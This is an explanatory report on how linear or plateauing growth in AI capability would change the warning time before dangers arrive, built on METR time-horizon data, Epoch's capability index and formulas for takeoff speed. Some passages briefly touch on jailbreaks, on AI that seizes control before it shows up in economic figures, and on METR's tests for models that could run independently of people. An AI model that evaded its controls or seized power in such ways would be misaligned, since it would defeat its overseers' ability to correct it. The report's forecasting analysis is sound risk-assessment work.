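# Linear growth and plateaus in AI capability, and how much time each would give to respond

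## What are the linear and plateau scenarios, and how is AI capability measured?

The linear and plateau scenarios describe two ways artificial intelligence (AI) might develop over the coming decades. In the linear scenario, frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) improve by about the same amount every year for a long time. In the plateau scenario, they improve for a while and then level off before AI is broadly better than people. In accelerating scenarios, by contrast, AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and each advance arrives sooner than the last. A plateau applies only to the frontier, so existing abilities could still become cheaper and spread to more users and countries, a process economists call diffusion.

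Many people find these two paths reassuring, usually because they would leave more time to respond. If capability climbs in steady steps, a dangerous ability should appear first in a weak form. Researchers can then study it, and companies and governments can agree on a response and put it into effect, before the strong form arrives. If capability plateaus before then, they have even longer. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), gives a standard version of this argument using the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Developers who find a jailbreak today can patch it in the next version, and on a slow path they could keep doing so. On a fast path, they might have to fix every such vulnerability before releasing a system that soon becomes too powerful to modify safely.

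Much of this argument depends on the words "steady" and "stops short". Both describe the shape of a curve, which varies with the quantity plotted.

### Four growth curves

Let C(t) be capability at time t on some scale, and C₀ its value at the start.

| Curve | Formula | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | C(t) = C₀ + at | A staircase with equal steps: every year adds a |
| Exponential | C(t) = C₀ · 2^(t/T) | Capability doubles every T years, so each step is as tall as everything below it |
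| Superexponential (hyperbolic case) | C(t) = C₀ / (1 − t/s) | Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the curve turns vertical at time s |
| Logistic | C(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | An S: nearly exponential at first, steepest at the midpoint m, then flattening under a ceiling L |

Growth is superexponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. The most extreme and famous case is hyperbolic growth, in which capability doubles by time s/2, again by 3s/4 and again by 7s/8, and would become infinite at time s. This is the mathematical origin of the word "singularity" in writing about AI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that frictions in real, finite systems usually slow growth long before that point, which produces an S-shaped curve.

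The logistic curve is the simplest model of a plateau. Long before the midpoint, its formula reduces to C(t) ≈ (L · e^(−rm)) · e^(rt), an ordinary exponential in which the ceiling L and the midpoint m appear only inside a single constant. A high ceiling with a late midpoint can therefore produce the same early data as a low ceiling with an early midpoint, so nobody can infer the height of a coming plateau from the first part of the curve. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives this as one reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its measurements, because tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. A plateau can also arrive abruptly, without gradual flattening beforehand.

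### Time horizon and the capability index

METR's measure, the time horizon, rates the difficulty of what a model can do by how long the work takes people. METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt a set of tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For some, METR uses experts' estimates or times from test runs. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools and software that lets it act over many steps, then makes six attempts at each of the more than one hundred tasks.

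The last step is to fit a curve for the agent's chance of success. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability – and capabilities generally – have no good y-axis*, writes it as

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, α sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the quantity METR wants to estimate. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent has an even chance of success. METR gets the 80% horizon from the same curve, and it is always shorter. With natural logarithms and an α of 1, for instance, it would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

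The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and success varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people whose times METR uses have no prior knowledge of the project. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to what a new freelancer could do in a day than to what an experienced employee could. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above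 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The capability index takes a different route. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and most benchmarks go stale within a few years or even months, because models start to score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a method for joining many of them into one long ruler. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The core is one equation:

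score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

The score of model m on benchmark b depends on the gap between the model's capability C_m and the benchmark's difficulty D_b. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. With a slope of 1, a model exactly level with the benchmark scores 50%, one that is one unit above it scores 73%, and one that is two units above it scores 88%. Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (least squares, with a small penalty against extreme values). Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if scores from other models link their benchmarks.

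Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the equation's predicted scores, and neither does stretching the whole scale and shrinking the slopes to match, so the zero point and the size of a unit are conventions. In the original paper, zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old and easy benchmark. For the public index, which now draws on 41 benchmarks, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test and warns that a value is meaningful only in comparison with others.

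Ho and colleagues acknowledge that giving each model a single number is a simplification. Claude models do better than their overall score predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests work with images. A highly specialised model can get a low index value while being excellent at its speciality. Developers can also train for the benchmarks, which would inflate the index without a matching gain in general ability.

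### "Linear" on which scale?

On their own scale, Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier has been gaining about 0.55 units a year. They also compared their scores with METR's measurements, for models that appear in both datasets, and fitted the relation

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

Adding 0.55 to C multiplies the time horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, whatever the starting point. So the same models, over the same years, trace a straight line on the index and an exponential in task length, with a doubling time of about four months by this arithmetic (the paper's main text gives five). The fit is good, with an R² of 0.85, but individual models deviate from it.

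The public index gives nearly the same result. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every four months or so. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of the time horizon before looking for changes in speed, because this puts progress on an approximately linear scale.

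Suppose instead that the time horizon grew linearly, from 16 hours to 32 in the first year, then to 48, then to 64. By the same rule of thumb, the index would gain 5 points in the first year, about 3 in the second and about 2 in the third. Steady progress in task length would therefore show up on the index as a slowdown that looks like the start of a plateau.

Lewis thinks neither scale is right. Saying that progress is steady requires an interval scale, on which a one-unit step is the same amount of improvement everywhere, just as one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature everywhere. The index's equal intervals come from the choice of σ, and other curves would fit the benchmark data about as well but space the models differently. The time horizon has a true zero and meaningful multiples, but treating it as a literal measure of capability gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had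 a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. On that reading, the 426-minute gain from one version update was a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

Lewis suspects that the exponential growth in task length partly reflects how long people take on harder tasks. The time a person needs seems to rise very steeply as a task gets harder for them. A multiplication fact takes a second, while an exam question for mathematics doctoral students might take an outsider weeks of study, yet few would say the doctoral student is a million times more able. If so, the logarithm of the time horizon is a better measure of capability than the time horizon itself. Lewis also gives a reasonable counterargument. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long is arguably twice as useful.

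This dispute matters less for the question of warning than it might seem, because rescaling the vertical axis changes the shape of the curve but not the dates. If a model becomes dangerous once it can handle a certain kind of month-long project, it crosses that line on the same day whether one plots hours, logarithms of hours or index points. The choice of axis does affect how people interpret a word like "linear". A straight line on the ECI at 14 points a year is linear growth by definition, yet task length grows about sevenfold every year along it, which few people picture when they hear of steady progress over decades. A claim that linear growth leaves time to respond is therefore incomplete without the scale and the slope.

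The same caution applies to the inputs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. Capability would then grow linearly if each equal step required ten times as much effective compute, and exponentially if capability rose in proportion to effective compute. They consider anything in between possible too.

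### When, how fast and how smoothly

CeSIA distinguishes three questions that discussions of steady progress often conflate. Timelines concern when advanced AI arrives. Takeoff speed concerns how fast AI then goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Continuity concerns whether capability follows a trend that people could have extrapolated or jumps unexpectedly.

The answers can combine in almost any way. AI might reach human level in 2060 and far surpass people within a month, or reach it in 2028 and take thirty years to get that far ahead. Growth can be fast without jumps, as on a hyperbolic curve, which is smooth until its very end, or slow with jumps, if long quiet stretches separate a few breakthroughs. CeSIA gives the atomic bomb as a historical example of a jump and computer processors as an example of steady improvement.

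In its reassuring form, the linear scenario assumes that advanced AI arrives late, then improves slowly and predictably. Linear growth guarantees only the predictability. If the line is steep, or if AI is already close to the level that matters, advanced AI could arrive soon. A plateau would mainly delay its arrival, perhaps indefinitely. The plateau scenario does not specify what would happen if the plateau ended.

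Takeoff speeds are also hard to compare because writers measure them from different starting points. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord measure from near-human AI to AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas, and they call a takeoff slow if it lasts years or decades. Two people can therefore agree on the date of every milestone and still disagree on whether the takeoff was slow.

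### Bostrom's "slow" and Christiano's

The idea that the speed of AI progress determines how much people can do about it draws heavily on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom distinguished three kinds of transition from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The speed of the transition affects which kinds of response are feasible.

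Bostrom's model of the speed fits in one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make it smarter with a given effort. If effort and difficulty rise in step, their ratio stays constant and intelligence grows linearly. If effort grows in proportion to the system's own intelligence while difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential, or faster if difficulty falls. If difficulty rises fast enough relative to effort, the ratio falls towards zero and growth levels off. Bostrom expected effort to increase once AI reached human level, because success would attract money and the AI would begin to contribute to the work itself, and he thought difficulty was likely to fall. He therefore judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely and a slow one, a category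 his book did much to establish, possible but less likely.

Bostrom's slow takeoff also begins later than the linear scenario, because he measures it from human-level AI. Someone who expects steady progress for decades may be thinking mainly of the years before that point, when AI is still worse than people at many things.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave "slow" a very different meaning. He argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a technology first because it is easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the world. Powerful AI would therefore develop from AI nearly as powerful, with large effects along the way. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, a test that AI Impacts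 reproduces in a study of historical growth rates.

An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, and one that doubles in a single year grows by 100%. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than two decades. Christiano's slow takeoff includes an economy that grows at about six times that rate and then accelerates further. He expected the transition from AI that could drive 50% growth to AI that could drive 100% growth to take years rather than decades. CeSIA quotes his comparison with the Industrial Revolution, only "10x-100x faster". Much of this would count as moderate in Bostrom's scheme. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes the confusing terminology, and one proposal there is to describe takeoffs as long or short in duration and to treat smoothness separately.

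Christiano's test also measures output, which may lag behind capability. Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, and an AI system that seized control before it had changed the economy much would not appear in growth figures beforehand. The test is good at distinguishing gradual economic upheaval from sudden upheaval, but it was never meant to show that governments would have decades to respond. An argument that linear growth is safe because it is "slow" in Christiano's sense mistakenly applies Bostrom's time scale to Christiano's term.

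### What "below superhuman" can mean in December 2026

Both scenarios are defined relative to a high level of capability, which AI approaches slowly in the linear scenario and stops short of in the plateau scenario. This report uses broadly superhuman AI as that level, meaning AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It falls between two levels defined by Genewein and colleagues. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms even large groups of experts, such as tens of thousands working together on a single problem for ten years.

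The choice of definition shifts forecasts by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two answers from one survey of AI researchers. The median estimate in 2023 was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires somebody to put the machines to work. A person who says that AI will stay "below human level" until late in the century may only be using the stricter definition.

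Genewein and colleagues describe current AI models as already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough. "Below superhuman" therefore no longer means worse than an expert at nearly everything outside a few games, as it might have ten years ago. In their examples, AI constructed a proof of finite-time blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups, written in the proof-checking language Lean. AI has also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and has found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted the patches.

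These measurements also have weaknesses. The agents METR tests do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones, and their success drops substantially when people judge the whole of the work instead of relying on an automatic test. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an attempt to put people and models on a common scale, describes measuring both on a single axis as open to serious objection.

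"Below broadly superhuman" thus means that experts still outperform AI at a meaningful share of cognitive tasks, whichever tasks those are. Progress might stall with AI still poor at long projects that depend on other people and on unwritten knowledge, but better than nearly any specialist at finding flaws in software. That would be a plateau as defined here. Whether it would also be safe depends on which particular abilities exceed those of experts and which don't, and neither a time horizon from software tasks nor an average over 41 benchmarks is enough to determine that.

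## How much warning time would each path give?

S is the level of capability at which people first recognise that a danger is coming, and D is the level at which the danger arrives. In cybersecurity, S might be the ability to find flaws in small programs, and D the ability to break into a well-defended company network without help. The warning time, W, is how long the most capable models take to get from S to D. The response time, R, is how long people need to confirm the danger, agree on a countermeasure and put it into effect. They have enough time if W is at least as long as R.

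*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI could fail, compares the interval between important changes to AI systems with the time needed to respond to them. Even when the response clearly takes longer than the interval, harm may not follow, because existing restrictions may still cover the change, and a developer can hold back a system until the safeguards are ready. Extra time doesn't guarantee safety either, since people may not use it.

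### The formulas

If the frontier gains a fixed amount r each year, the warning time is the remaining gap divided by the speed:

W = (D − S) / r.

On an exponential path with growth rate g, capability rises from S to S · e^(gW) in time W. Setting this equal to D and taking logarithms gives

W = ln(D/S) / g.

With a doubling time of T, g = ln 2 / T, so W is the number of doublings from S to D multiplied by T.

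Warning time depends on the difference between D and S if growth is linear, and on their ratio if growth is exponential. When D is far above S, a danger level ten times higher gives about ten times as much warning under linear growth. Under exponential growth it adds 3.3 doublings, or 23 months if capability doubles every seven months.

For a logistic curve with a ceiling L above D and an early growth rate of g, the warning time is

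W = [ln(D/S) + ln((L − S)/(L − D))] / g.

The first logarithm gives the warning time under exponential growth, and the second gives the extra time from the curve's flattening. If L is at or below D, the frontier never reaches the danger level and the warning time is infinite.

The extra time is small unless the ceiling is just above D. With a ceiling at twice the danger level, the fraction in the second logarithm is less than 2, so the flattening adds less than one doubling time. A ceiling 10% above D adds at most 3.5 doubling times, and one 1% above it adds at most 6.7. If the doubling time is seven months, those limits are seven months, two years and just under four years. A plateau therefore tends either to keep capability from ever reaching D or to delay it only briefly, and early data don't show which will happen.

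### What late detection costs

Detection takes time even when everything works. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a new model's time horizon, sometimes publishes much later, and skips some models. A developer may also use a model internally before anyone outside can test it. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern once it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it.

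If people recognise the signal a year late, they lose a year of warning on any curve that reaches D. That matters little on a line that takes centuries to get there, but it is a fifth of the available time on an exponential that takes five years. AI capability also keeps growing during the delay. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it will be 3.3 times as long by the time people recognise the signal as it was when they should have.

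A test can also give a prompt but inaccurate result. METR (2026) reports that its time horizon estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions, partly because it has only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours. If capability grows exponentially, missing a signal until capability has doubled delays the response by one doubling time, wherever on the curve this happens. If capability grows linearly, the delay is S/r, where S is the capability level at which the signal should have been noticed and r is the growth rate, so the delay is short for an early signal and long for a late one.

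Suppose a government decides to act when capability reaches half the level it considers dangerous. If capability grows linearly from near zero, about half of the total time is still left. If it doubles every seven months, seven months are left, no matter how many years the growth has taken so far. At that rate, capability is at only 30% of the dangerous level a year before reaching it, and at 9% two years before.

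To leave enough time on an exponential path, the alarm has to go off at or below

S = D · 2^(−R/T).

If a response takes three years and capability doubles every seven months, the alarm would have to be set at about 1/35 of the danger level. If capability doubles every four months, it would have to be set at 1/512. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a government-led project, recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would trigger a pause, and the formula shows roughly how large that buffer would have to be. An alarm set that low would go off for models that look harmless, and officials would still have to take it seriously.

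Some dangers give a late signal because they require many steps in a row. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models certain cyberattacks as chains in which every phase must succeed, so the chance of completing the attack is the product of the chances at each phase. Part of its evidence comes from a test in which AI agents attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. If each step had the same chance of success, a model with a 90% chance per step would complete all 32 about 3% of the time. At 95% it would succeed 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52%. A tester who counted only completed attacks would see almost nothing for a long time and then a sudden rise. Testers who track the individual steps would see progress much earlier, which gives them a lower S and a longer warning.

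Testers can also extrapolate instead of waiting. In November 2025, METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, for two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, and AI that can acquire and keep the resources to run independently of people. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. It then projected the horizon six months ahead, using a range of growth rates from OpenAI's earlier models. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use 60 days before the release.

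The 97.5th percentile of these projections, a near-worst case, was 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered 20 hours a safe upper limit and judged that even this horizon was too short for either danger. In effect, it estimated that W was at least six months, unless an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power broke the trend.

This is a sensible way to use a trend, but METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, and none of its tasks is longer than 30 hours. That limit is at about the point where METR's reassurance ended. Once models pass it, testers can't use the time horizon to tell how close they are to either danger, and need longer tasks or another kind of evidence.

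### A worked example

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four scenarios for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on policy. They built the scenarios mainly from published research and interviews with experts, and added simple extrapolations to make them concrete. For software engineering, they start from a time horizon of 137 minutes, METR's figure for GPT-5, and a doubling time of seven months. They then apply four rules:

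- If progress stalls, the horizon levels off at twice its starting value, or 274 minutes.
- If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last.
- If progress continues, every doubling takes seven months.
- If progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

By mid-2030, these rules give horizons of about four hours, two days, 24 days and more than a month. Hobbs and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and don't assign them probabilities. They stop extrapolating at 43,830 minutes, an average calendar month, because they assume the time horizon is no longer a useful indicator of capability beyond that point.

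As an illustration, the table uses 43,830 minutes for D and GPT-5's 137 minutes for S, although Hobbs and colleagues do not claim that AI becomes dangerous at 43,830 minutes. It shows the warning time under each rule and under a linear path, which they did not include. The linear path assumes that the first doubling takes the full seven months.

| Rule | Time to 43,830 minutes | Time to 10,020 minutes (a working month) | Time left when halfway to 43,830 minutes |
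|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at 274 minutes | Never | Never | Never gets halfway |
| Gains 68.5 minutes every 7 months | About 370 years | 84 years | 187 years |
| Each doubling takes 30% longer | 15 years | 7.9 years | 4 years |
| Every doubling takes 7 months | 4.9 years | 3.6 years | 7 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 3.4 years | 2.8 years | 3 months |

If the doubling time stays constant at seven months, growth is exponential. The danger level is 320 times the starting level, or 8.3 doublings, so capability would reach it in 58 months.

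In the slowing case the doublings take 7 months, then 9.1, then 11.8, each 30% longer than the last. The total for n doublings is 7 × (1.3ⁿ − 1)/0.3 months, so even with this marked and permanent slowdown, the frontier reaches the danger level after 8.3 doublings, in 184 months, or about 15 years. The eighth doubling alone takes more than three and a half years. Growth of this kind never levels off, and the horizon eventually rises roughly in proportion to time raised to the power 2.6.

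The matching formula for the accelerating case is 7 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1, which gives 41 months. However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 70 months (about 5.8 years), so the uncertainty about D, which matters a lot on a straight line, hardly matters here. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary. They estimate that the AI systems in their accelerating scenario, which match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last and in 2034 if it came 3% faster.

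On the stalled path, the horizon stops growing at 274 minutes, less than 1% of the way to the danger level, so the warning time is infinite. METR has since measured horizons well above 274 minutes.

For the linear path, the rate of gain comes from the same trend. If the horizon doubles every seven months and is now 137 minutes, it was 68.5 minutes seven months ago and has gained 68.5 minutes since. At that rate, closing the remaining gap of 43,693 minutes would take 638 seven-month steps, or about 372 years. At twice that rate, it would take about 186 years.

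Both the 4.9-year path and the 370-year path are "steady". They start from the same model and match over the previous seven months, but the 370-year path is a straight line in minutes, while the 4.9-year path is roughly a straight line on Epoch AI's capability index. To reach the danger level in 4.9 years, the 370-year path would have to gain about 5,250 minutes every seven months, 77 times as much as it does. Someone who hears that AI is improving steadily may picture centuries of warning when the chart being described implies five years. At the four-month doubling time that matches the index's recent slope, the chart implies less than three years.

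A month also has to be defined carefully, because the time horizon counts working hours. A calendar month is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, and a task that long would take a full-time employee more than four months. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, use a working month of 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. They regard a one-month horizon as a possible danger point because new employees often begin to be useful after about a month, so an AI system at that level might be able to pick up the background knowledge of a job as a person does. They could not rule out that such a system would be transformative even at 50% reliability, and possibly able to cause catastrophic harm.

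If D is one working month, the constant-doubling path reaches it in early 2029, 3.6 years after GPT-5's release in August 2025. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was mid-2029. They add that even if their absolute measurements were off by a factor of ten, agents would complete many software tasks of days or weeks in under a decade. Because growth on this path is exponential, a tenfold error moves the date by only 23 months, whereas on the linear path it would cut the warning time by about nine-tenths or multiply it by ten.

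Warning times also vary between kinds of work. Hobbs and colleagues list starting levels and doubling times for seven kinds of task, though they have fewer data for the six outside software engineering. Continuing each trend to 43,830 minutes gives about 1.2 years for PhD-level science questions, 2.1 for competition mathematics, 7.3 for controlling a simulated robot arm and 15 for driving a car. A low level today is weak evidence of a long warning. The trend for using a computer to achieve a set goal starts from tasks of under two minutes, but it takes 4.9 years, the same as software engineering, because its doubling time is four months instead of seven.

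### When would there be enough time?

Slow progress leaves time to respond if r stays below (D − S)/R, or if the ceiling is below D. On an exponential path, there is time to respond if the doubling time is longer than R divided by the number of doublings left.

Slow progress now is reassuring only if there is a reason to expect r to stay below the limit. In the OECD example, a linear path would leave enough time for a ten-year response if the horizon gained less than about 4,370 minutes a year. With seven-month doublings, the horizon gains only about 310 minutes in the first year, one-fourteenth of that limit. An observer who measured the slope that year would conclude that people had plenty of time, but the frontier would reach the danger level in under five years.

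The remaining gap can also be small, because some dangers require far less than broadly superhuman AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes thresholds at which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, committed to stronger safeguards. One was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely at Anthropic. AI could reach either threshold while still performing worse than experts in most fields.

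If some danger arrived at a horizon of 20 hours, the linear path from GPT-5 would give nine years of warning instead of 370, and the path with seven-month doublings would give under two years. A plateau at 30 hours would come too late to prevent that danger, but would still prevent any danger that required a month-long horizon. A plateau makes the warning time infinite only if it falls short of the dangerous level, and a plateau short of superhuman capability may not.

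Companies disagree about where the danger levels are. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk depends on what a model can do, such as automating the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether a model adds enough expected harm at a severe scale. As Anterola and colleagues note, a model can reach the first without triggering the second, and Anthropic dropped its cyber category from the framework it issued in February 2026. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) adds that nobody can reliably confirm that a model has crossed a published threshold. Two governments relying on different companies' thresholds could look at the same model and disagree about whether any warning time was left.

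Anterola and colleagues try to make the levels comparable by estimating harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then compare the result with and without AI. D would be the capability at which the added harm passes an agreed limit. D depends on how a developer releases the model, because more people can misuse a model that anyone can download and modify. The same capability might therefore be above D in a downloadable model but below it when access is controlled. The calculation is feasible for cyberattacks, though many of its inputs are still illustrative guesses. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support a number.

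The proposed threshold for AI that automates AI research is different. Developers would measure the usual rate of progress and check whether a new model breaks the trend. This fits the worry that progress itself will speed up. But the formulas above assume that r and g are constant, so a warning time calculated before the break would be an overestimate after it.

Warning time also depends on how reliably an AI must perform the dangerous task. By METR's trend, AI will be able to do at an 80% success rate about 14 months from now what it can do at 50% today, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A danger that requires dependable work therefore arrives later than the 50% horizon suggests. An attacker who can keep trying needs less reliability. METR's fitted curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so a model whose 80% horizon is a quarter of its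 50% horizon succeeds one time in five on tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon. If a 20% success rate is enough, the danger would arrive about 14 months earlier than the 50% horizon suggests. In practice, retrying helps less than this because models fail some tasks every time.

People would have to deal with more than one danger. Suppose that three of them require horizons of 20, 80 and 320 hours. On an exponential path with a seven-month doubling time, each would arrive 14 months after the last. If each response takes three years and begins only when its danger arrives, the third danger would come before the first response was complete. On the linear path, the second would come about 31 years after the first, and the third more than a century after that. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to plan security measures for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared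 for a dangerous capability is much worse than developing the means to test for it too early.

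## What could keep AI progress steady for decades?

Diminishing returns are the main candidate. Developers multiply the computing power behind frontier models every year, and scores on Epoch AI's capability index have recently risen in roughly equal steps. If each step takes several times the resources of the last, progress stays steady only while developers keep multiplying those resources. Whether linear growth could last for decades then depends on how long the supply of chips, electricity, money and research ideas can grow fast enough.

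Many people who expect slow change think businesses and institutions will take decades to adopt AI, however fast it improves. They may well be right, but slow adoption would delay AI's effects on the economy much more than it would delay dangerous capabilities.

### Why multiplying inputs can give equal steps

Let E be effective compute and E₀ its starting level. If returns are logarithmic, capability follows

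C = C₀ + k · log₁₀(E/E₀),

where k is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in E. Suppose k is one point and E starts at one unit. If effective compute grows tenfold a year for five years, it reaches 100,000 units and capability rises by five points, one each year.

Now suppose developers stop multiplying their compute and instead add 100,000 units every year. After ten more years they have 1.1 million units, 11 times the level at year five. The logarithm of 11 is 1.04, so those ten years bring about one point, even though each of them adds as much compute as years one through five combined. The first of the ten years brings 0.30 points and the last brings 0.04. If developers kept adding compute at this rate, the second point would take 90 years and the third 900.

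The yearly gain under this rule is k · log₁₀(g), where g is the factor by which effective compute grows in a year. A constant g gives a straight line, with a gentler slope if g is lower. If g keeps falling towards 1, the line bends towards a plateau.

The rule gets some support from scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's performance and its size, training data and training compute. In their usual form, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the model's prediction error by about the same fraction, so the absolute improvement shrinks each time. But Hobbs and colleagues stress that scaling laws describe past data and don't guarantee that more scale will keep bringing useful gains. Genewein and colleagues mention cases where simple scaling laws don't hold, and they interpret recent benchmark results as showing that capabilities have grown faster than linearly over time. The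 logarithmic rule seems a reasonable working assumption for the capability index, but not for METR's time horizon.

Genewein and colleagues base their estimate of tenfold yearly growth on three trends. Computing power per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Under the logarithmic rule, the contributions of the three trends add up, so if one stops, progress slows by that trend's share.

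| Inputs that keep multiplying | Growth in effective compute | Gain per year | Time to gain one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25× a year | 1.05 points | 11 months |
| Hardware and algorithms, with flat spending | 4.5× a year | 0.65 points | 18 months |
| Hardware only | 1.5× a year | 0.18 points | 5.7 years |
| None (the same amount of compute added every year) | Falls towards 1× | Keeps shrinking | 9 years for the first point, 90 for the second |

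Flat spending would slow progress by a little under 40%, reducing the public index's recent gains of 14 points a year to just under 9. By the rule of thumb that 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the horizon would double about every seven months instead of every four. If hardware were the only source of growth, it would double about every two years. These conversions are rough because they assume that the rule holds and that the three trends account for all of the index's recent rise. They suggest that an end to the investment boom would not, by itself, make progress as slow as people imagine when they hear the word "plateau".

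### How long can spending and chip production keep growing?

Growth in spending is the least sustainable trend. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), annual investment in AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's output. If it kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would match today's world output in about five years. Even at 70% a year, the rate at which the largest cloud companies have been raising their investment, it would take less than nine years. Neither rate could last for decades unless AI made the economy grow at a comparable pace.

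Some financial strain is already visible. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. Companies can borrow beyond that point, but lenders will eventually want to see returns.

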